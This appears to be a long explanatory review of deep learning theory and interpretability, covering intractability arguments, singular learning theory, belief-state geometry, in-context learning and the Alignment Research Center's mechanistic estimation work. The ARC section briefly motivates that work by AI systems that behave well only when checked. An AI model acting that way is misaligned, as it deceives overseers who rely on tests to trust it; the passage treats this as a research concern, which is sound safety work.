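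That would be as bad for reverse engineers as for theorists, though it threatens theories of aggregate quantities less. Nobody can work out a large network's weights without training it, but theorists can predict that its sharpness will level off near 2 divided by the learning rate. Wolfram himself accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist. Only research on particular networks can show whether the facts people care about lie in those pockets.

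### A proof that learning cannot produce a mind

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no practical method can learn to behave like a person. If they are right, a theory of learning machines might reveal little about minds.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer can have as many examples as necessary and use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random choice would. For example, if two of eight possible actions are human-like in each situation, the program has to succeed only slightly more often than the 25% expected from random choice. The method does not have to find such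 a program every time.

van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable. As situations become more complicated, the time and data that any method needs grow so fast that it soon becomes useless. Their proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022, under a standard assumption close to P and NP being different. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which.

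Suppose Dr Ingenia had a practical method. The solver could treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviour, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. A score clearly above 50% would mean a perfect program exists, and a score near 50% would mean none does. The solver could then solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

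van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that psychologists who treat such systems as models of the mind get a distorted picture of it. They still think of cognition as a kind of computation. What they reject is "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step in which the solver treats arbitrary labels as human behaviour. For that step to work, Dr Ingenia's method has to succeed on any examples a computer can generate efficiently, including labels from a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more structured than that, since chess players, for example, generally follow the rules. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers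 cannot learn to classify ImageNet photographs, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection seems decisive. The theorem resembles no free lunch with a limit on computing time, because it rules out an efficient method that can learn from every source. It remains open whether human behaviour is one of the hard sources, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is easy. One could try to repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. But people usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and a learner that saw their written steps might have a much easier task.

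Language models also give a reason to doubt that the theorem applies to what people write. The theorem's standard was only slightly better than chance, and even GPT-2 small predicted new text far better than uniform guessing. However, a single model cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows.

### Poggio's case for shared laws

A theory of learning in a structured world has to specify the structure. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) propose two principles that they think apply to both brains and machines. They argue that evolution and engineering have both produced intelligence, so the principles behind the two are probably shared or closely connected. They compare AI today to electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them.

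Poggio and Gabrieli's first principle, sparse compositionality, is that the functions worth learning are built from simple parts with few inputs each. An arbitrary function of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A function built as a tree of two-input parts needs only 99 parts with four entries each, or 396 entries in total. Poggio and Gabrieli say that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into layers of small parts like these. A deep network with matching layers is a natural way to represent such a function.

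But a function can have this structure and still be impossible to learn in practice. Cryptographic functions are also built from small parts, since computers can calculate them efficiently, but they are designed so that nobody can work them out from examples. The second principle, genericity, is meant to explain why ordinary learning problems are easier. Roughly, the right answer has to be related to simple features of the input that gradient descent can detect.

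If three committee members vote at random, someone who knows one vote can guess the majority's choice correctly 75% of the time, so a learner can start from single votes and improve. But knowing one or even two votes doesn't help in guessing whether the number of yes votes is odd. Poggio and Gabrieli acknowledge that genericity is more of a conjecture than their first principle is. Without it, their account would not explain why gradient descent finds good solutions.

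Even if both principles are correct, they may explain only what all intelligent systems have in common. Aerodynamics applies to both birds and aircraft, but nobody could derive a sparrow's anatomy from it. Kosoy points out that evolution selected people for skills like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet people can also write code and design rockets. She thinks this is another hint of a general law, some guarantee that intelligent agents can do well in very different environments, but nobody has yet stated that guarantee precisely.

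Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of failure show there is no theory to find. They point out that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has revealed new regularities to explain, that researchers from many more fields now work on it, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but partial successes such as μP are better evidence that a theory is possible.

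### Newell's warning about experiments

Reverse engineering without theory can produce many findings without answering general questions, a problem psychologists met long ago. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, commented on his colleagues' symposium papers in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He admired the individual experiments but doubted that they were adding up to an understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied and about two dozen either-or questions they had asked, such as whether people process information one item at a time or all at once. Experiments seldom settled these questions, and researchers kept moving on to new phenomena. Newell wanted psychologists to build complete models of how people perform a task, and to explain many tasks with a single model.

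Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are building a similar list that includes curve detectors, induction heads and the circuit that links "Dallas" to "Austin". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. At two hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and produce a thousand diagrams, but no rule for predicting the next one. AI systems could draw the diagrams faster, but someone would still have to find the rule.

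Experiments on one network may not reveal what a slightly different one will learn, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Better data may not be enough either. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a proof by Rich and colleagues that inferring mental processes from behaviour is intractable, even with complete and error-free observations. This proof, like those about finding the smallest circuit, does not mean that every case is hard.

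Newell's criticism applies to experiments that nobody tries to combine, but some reverse engineers do combine theirs. Wu and colleagues did so in the dispute over permutation networks, though they needed mathematics as well as experiments.

### Whether mathematics is too slow

Even people who want a theory worry that it will arrive too late. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that interpreting large models reliably may require much more sophisticated mathematics. But finding correct statements and proving them is slow, and engineering practice changes so quickly that developers may be using a different design by the time theorists have explained the current one.

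The essay compares the task to algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. Students begin with tedious details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, and only later gain tools that work on shapes they have never seen. A theory of deep networks might also need years of work that seems to have little to do with them. The essay therefore calls this work a bet that is likely to succeed only if there is plenty of time. A commenter doubted even that, having seen no rigorous theory of deep learning lead to significant practical results, though μP is a fairly clear exception.

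Kosoy told Petillo that she thought AI capable of threatening human survival was still several decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had funded her work, thought there was too little time to develop a theory and turned to influencing policy. AI's rapid progress since then has strengthened the objection that time is too short, but it has also made mathematical research much faster.

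On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of a large set of results from an unreleased model. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports 722 papers and an average of three hours of model work per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the total as 372 problems out of about 4,000 attempted. Of the 372, 63% were fully solved and most of the rest were solved in special cases. The paper estimates, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost about 11 times that, which is still cheap for research mathematics.

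According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a manager who sets the architecture of a project while people around the world fill in the holes. AI can now fill in many of the holes. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to turn ordinary proofs into checkable code is changing mathematics.

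Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is a limited job for a famous problem, because mathematicians agreed on the question long ago, but in the theory of deep learning the question is often in dispute. Checking every step of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues in Lean would not answer Guerzhoy's objection, which is about whether the examples in the theorem represent human behaviour.

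AI is beginning to help with definitions as well. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) compares an AI agent with a human expert working on the same problem. The agent's version cost $70 and took two hours of computation and a day of human review, while the expert's took about five days. The agent also identified a property that needed to be stated, which the expert had overlooked. However, its own simulated reviews missed many of its errors, and the expert's version was clearer.

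*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) goes further by having AI agents propose what to prove. A reviewer must block any conjecture that is false, already known or routine. These criteria work for pure mathematics, but a theory of deep networks also needs assumptions that are approximately true of real networks. Choosing those assumptions takes experiments, which a proof assistant can't run.

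Making proofs easier to produce does not automatically give people understanding, either. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. How much this matters depends on which of Kosoy's reasons for wanting a theory one shares. A guarantee about an AI system could be useful even if nobody could follow the proof, as long as people understood the statement and its assumptions, but a new vocabulary for thinking about AI is useful only to people who have learned it.

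Simon and colleagues considered whether AI might understand itself before people do. They thought AI was unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and expected the breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with it. This is less certain now that a model has solved hundreds of open problems in about three hours each. But their other reason for continuing still holds, which is that unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves, the people overseeing them will need a theory they can follow.

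## Combining theory with reverse engineering

Several groups combine theory with reverse engineering. Some of their results explain known facts, while others predicted something nobody had measured, which is a much harder test.

### An exchange between theorists and reverse engineers

Simon and colleagues propose that theorists and reverse engineers help each other. Theorists would work out from the data and the training when the assumptions behind the search for circuits hold, such as the assumption that features are directions, and would explain how circuits form. Reverse engineers would supply facts for theorists to explain. They are well placed to find such facts because they pay close attention to the structure of the data, which theorists usually replace with something much simpler.

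For example, a network can represent three concepts with two units, but this works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. A theorist who knew how often they did could calculate when a network should represent them this way.

So far, findings from reverse engineering have mostly prompted theory, rather than the other way round. Reverse engineers found waves in networks trained on modular addition, which led theorists to derive those waves mathematically. Induction heads prompted similar work, and in 2024 Eshaan Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent can produce one in a simplified two-layer transformer. Also in 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues (2026) traced such shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.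 The main components of a table of these frequencies are therefore waves, which place the months round a circle.

The theorists worked out these derivations after the discoveries, so they knew what answer they needed. But their account of the months goes beyond the original finding, because it implies that other cyclic concepts with similar statistics should also form circles.

### Counting the weight settings that work

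Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a network by the shape of the loss around its weights. It considers a learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights instead of following one path through training. By Bayes' rule, n examples multiply the probability of each setting by e^(−n × loss), where the loss is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The sum of the results over a region of settings measures the evidence for that region, and the region's free energy is minus the natural logarithm of that sum. The learner therefore favours regions with low free energy.

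Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Settings much more than 1/n above L hardly count. With 10,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.001 higher than L gets only e^(−10), or about 0.005%, of the best setting's weight. What matters is therefore the share of settings within about 1/n of the best. As a margin ε shrinks, the share of settings within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Putting 1/n in place of ε gives a total of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), so

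free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

A low λ means that many settings do about equally well. Compare two losses that each depend on two weights and have a minimum of zero:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁² alone, they form a strip of width 2√ε, because w₂ can take any value. The area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

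With 10,000 examples, ln n is 9.2, so the difference of 1/2 in λ favours the strip by 4.6 nats, or a factor of 100.

According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), λ is half the number of weights in a regular model, where the data determine every weight. Deep networks are singular, meaning some changes to the weights don't affect the outputs. In the four-weight network, doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving w₂ leaves every output the same, so λ is at most 3/2 rather than 2.

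The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one solution has a λ of 5 and another has a λ of 20 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. The formula favors the simpler solution below about 14,000 examples and the more accurate one above that, because nL grows faster than ln n. Researchers in developmental interpretability, which applies this theory to training, expect networks to learn through a series of such switches, and expect new circuits to appear when the switches happen.

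### Watching λ during training

Nobody can survey every weight setting of a real network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a practical estimate. A program makes random changes to the trained weights, staying nearby and favouring settings with a low loss. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss after the changes − loss of the trained network)

where β controls how strongly the program favours a low loss. In a direction where the loss curves upwards, the changes raise it by 1/(2nβ) on average, so each such direction adds 1/2. If nβ is 1,000 and the loss rises by 0.012, λ is about 12, the same as for a regular model with 24 weights.

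In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues used these estimates to follow the training of small transformers, including a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They divided the training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then examined the model's behaviour and attention heads. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally induction heads. The estimate marked when parts of a known circuit appeared, but did not show what those parts did.

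*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the estimate to vary the weights of one attention head at a time. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applies the original estimate to small transformers whose heads come to handle separate ranges of numbers.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tried a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The model had to close brackets in the right order, so that the closing bracket after "([" has to be "]". They identified a five-stage circuit using interventions alone. Then, for all 154 saved versions of the model from its training, they measured how sharply the loss rises when the weights of each of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers change.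 If the circuit and the loss geometry describe the same computation, a component's weights should become more tightly constrained as the model comes to depend on it.

The two tended to change together. Their changes from one saved version of the model to the next had a median correlation of 0.51, but most of this reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. These measurements could not yet show that a particular mechanism had formed in a model of this size.

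Ji and colleagues found that the standard estimate of λ for Pythia-1B did not describe the trained network. The random changes used to compute it moved each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions. Restricting the changes enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the restriction. The measurements that worked came from the curvature of the loss, which researchers could already calculate without singular learning theory.

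### Whether a Bayesian theory applies to gradient descent

Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than weighing all possible settings. In the formula, switches happen as the amount of data grows, but in training they happen as the number of steps grows. Researchers who use the theory treat steps as a rough substitute for data, but have not derived that substitution for ordinary training. Deep linear networks also learn in stages, and Saxe and colleagues calculated the timing of each stage without using λ.

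There is some evidence that Bayesian learners and trained networks tend to arrive at the same functions. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues estimated how probable particular functions were for a Bayesian learner and counted how often repeated training runs found them. These probabilities and frequencies were closely related on several data sets. The result supports using a Bayesian theory to predict which functions training finds, but it is weaker evidence about the order in which circuits form.

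A separate dispute concerns generalisation. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the theory predicts that the average loss on new examples will exceed the best possible by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. If a million weights all counted fully, λ would be 500,000, and training on 50,000 examples would leave an excess of 10 nats, although guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. With a λ of 5,000, the excess would be 0.1 nats. A low λ could therefore explain how a network with far more weights than training examples does well on new ones.

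Joar Skalse objected in the 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that this leaves out the main thing people want explained. Someone could design a network in which most weight settings produce absurd functions and very few produce sensible ones. The theory would apply to it just as well, and would correctly predict that it learns slowly. So the theory does not explain why the functions that ordinary networks tend to learn suit photographs and text. Skalse is right about this gap, which resembles the one that Sterkenburg and colleagues found in compression bounds.

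### Predicting the shape of a network's activations

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues started from the data and derived a pattern that a transformer's activations should form. They used computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what any perfect predictor has to keep track of. Then they trained a transformer and looked for the pattern.

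The main example was the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three kinds of token, both labelled A, B and C. Suppose that at each step the state has a 90% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. The new state then produces the token with the same letter 85% of the time and each of the other tokens 7.5% of the time. An observer who sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is.

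| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row is a belief state, and since its three numbers add up to 100%, we can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points for all possible histories form a fractal. The points for histories that end in A form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole pattern, and so do the points for B and the points for C. Each copy contains smaller copies.

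The transformer was trained only on tokens, to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues recorded its activations over all the inputs and fitted a linear map from them to the observer's beliefs. A two-dimensional slice of the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. Over training, the match improved as the loss fell. They also reported that the activations held information about the whole future of the sequence, including distinctions that make no difference to the next token.

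This is one of the best predictions anyone has made about the inside of a network, because the pattern was intricate and was derived from the data-generating process alone. But the linear map is a kind of probe, so it shows that the beliefs are present without showing how the transformer computes them. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier tokens at once.

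Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues took up that problem in their 2025 paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. They started with theory's equations for perfect prediction and changed them to allow for what attention can do in a single pass. This architectural limit explained how the network departed from the ideal algorithm. The new equations predicted the attention pattern, the information that heads copy, and the distorted shapes in the activations after the first layer.

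Both studies used processes the researchers had defined themselves. Nobody has a comparable description of English, so there is no fractal to look for in a commercial language model. The method can still suggest what kinds of structure to expect, such as a continuous shape where someone using a sparse autoencoder might look for separate features.

### Three explanations of learning from a prompt

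In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers who study rational behaviour, circuits and training have all examined it, and in some small cases their explanations fit together.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, a 2024 paper by Ezra Edelman and colleagues, is a clear example of combining theory with reverse engineering. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with different probabilities in every sequence. The best strategy is to count what has followed the current token so far. In the sequence ABAABABA, the current token is A, which has been followed by B three times and by A once. If all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. A learner that only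 counted how common each letter is would estimate (3 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 40%, and one that had learned nothing would estimate 50%.

The transformers went through all three kinds of prediction during training. They first assigned equal probabilities, then relied on how common each token was, and then switched abruptly to the best strategy. The circuit that carried out this last strategy was a variant of the induction head that averages over every earlier occurrence of the current token. Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model mathematically and found evidence that the simpler strategy delays the better one. The rational model identifies the goal, the circuit shows how the transformer reaches it, and the analysis of training helps to explain the delay.

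Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), asked when a network learns a general strategy and when it memorises the tasks it was trained on. For example, a network might be trained on sequences of tosses from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and then shown 100 tosses of a new coin, 60 of them heads. The memorising strategy treats the new coin as one of the two old ones, almost certainly the second, and predicts heads with a probability of 80%. The general strategy allows for any coin and predicts about 60%. If the network predicts 64%, it behaves as if it gave the memorising strategy about a fifth of the weight.

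Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a process that shifts weight between the two strategies. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complicated because the network has to store those tasks. The general strategy can therefore outweigh memorising early in training but not later, a switch much like the one in the free-energy formula. With a few adjustable constants, their model closely matched transformers' predictions throughout training, in settings that included drawing balls from urns and fitting lines. It also correctly predicted that increasing the number of training tasks would delay the switch to memorising by a more than proportional amount.

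This analysis didn't use the transformers' weights, so different circuits could produce the same predictions. The researchers also came up with the two candidate strategies themselves. This works when the training tasks are coins or straight lines, but it would be hard to list the strategies available to a model trained on most of the internet.

### Estimating what a network does without running it

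The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wants explanations that a computer can use, even if no person can read them. Unlike compact proofs, these explanations don't have to allow for the worst case. The Center accepts estimates, which it calculates from a network's weights by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless it knows a reason for them to be related.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives an example in which a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a disaster is 10^(−18). Measuring each condition separately takes about three million runs, but finding one disaster by trying random inputs would take about 10^18.

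The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would guess that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 inputs as 1 and leaves all the others at 0 until someone finds a reason for the pattern in the weights. The Center takes this counterintuitive approach because it worries about AI systems that behave well whenever anyone is checking. Good behaviour in a sample is little evidence of how such systems behave the rest of the time.

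Its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator may need a hint about the network's structure, at most about as long as the list of weights. The conjecture is bold enough that, if true, it would let people estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

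In 2025 the Center's methods matched sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random direction lies on the correct side of many random planes at once. The Center also had an algorithm and the outline of a proof for networks with random weights, and a partial solution for networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer.

The four-weight network shows how such an estimate works. If the network has its starting weights and x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the hidden unit's input z has mean 0.5 and variance 1. A standard formula then gives the average of its ReLU as 0.698, so the average output is −2 × 0.698 + 1, or −0.396. Averaging the output over ten thousand random inputs instead would typically be off by about 0.015.

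In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu and colleagues correct for this by calculating each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Cumulants are statistics that include averages, variances and correlations between pairs of units, as well as higher-order relationships among three or more. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives a more accurate result. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth with random weights and polynomial units, the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width.

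Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units in each layer, and compared the results with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked relationships among four units. The error fell as networks became wider, at the rate the theory predicted, but it stopped falling when they removed two corrections that the theory required.

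The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to run the network on 5,700 random inputs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling that many inputs would usually find no such event. The Alignment Research Center's earlier *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared methods on small transformers, and those based on the network's internals also beat plain sampling. But they lost to importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to cause the event, according to Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*.

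The 2026 figures count arithmetic operations. The new method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet written an efficient version. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes networks with random weights as the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training.

### The difficulty of trained networks

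That step is much harder, because training creates relationships that random weights almost never have. For example, three yes-or-no signals can look unrelated in every pair and still always contain an even number of yeses. An estimate based only on pairs would miss this pattern. Tracking every group of units in a large network is impossible, so the estimator needs a way to identify the groups that matter.

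*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, shows how little anyone can explain so far. The researchers spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the researchers managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Worked out the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights |
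| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimated the accuracy about as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Found roles for 5 of the 16 hidden units, but no adequate estimate |

The smallest network compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁, by calculating a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which hidden units are active. It would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were equal whenever x₀ and x₁ were close, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. About one input in 13,000 falls between the tilted boundary and the correct one, and the network gets those inputs wrong.

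For the network with 432 weights, the researchers found units that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. Although many reverse engineers would call that a success, the Alignment Research Center does not, because the researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their design or calculate how much their approximations mattered.

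The Alignment Research Center proposes building the explanation during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code that they couldn't learn by running it. If a network's weights could hide its workings in that way, studying the finished network would not help, but a program that tracked every training step might still be able to identify the purpose of each change. This would connect the theory of training with reverse engineering more closely than λ does, because the history of the weights would be part of the explanation. However, Mike Winer writes in the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of learned structure.

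Paul Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026 and set out its chances in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, but puts the odds at "less than 50-50" that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance the researchers will know within 6 to 12 months.
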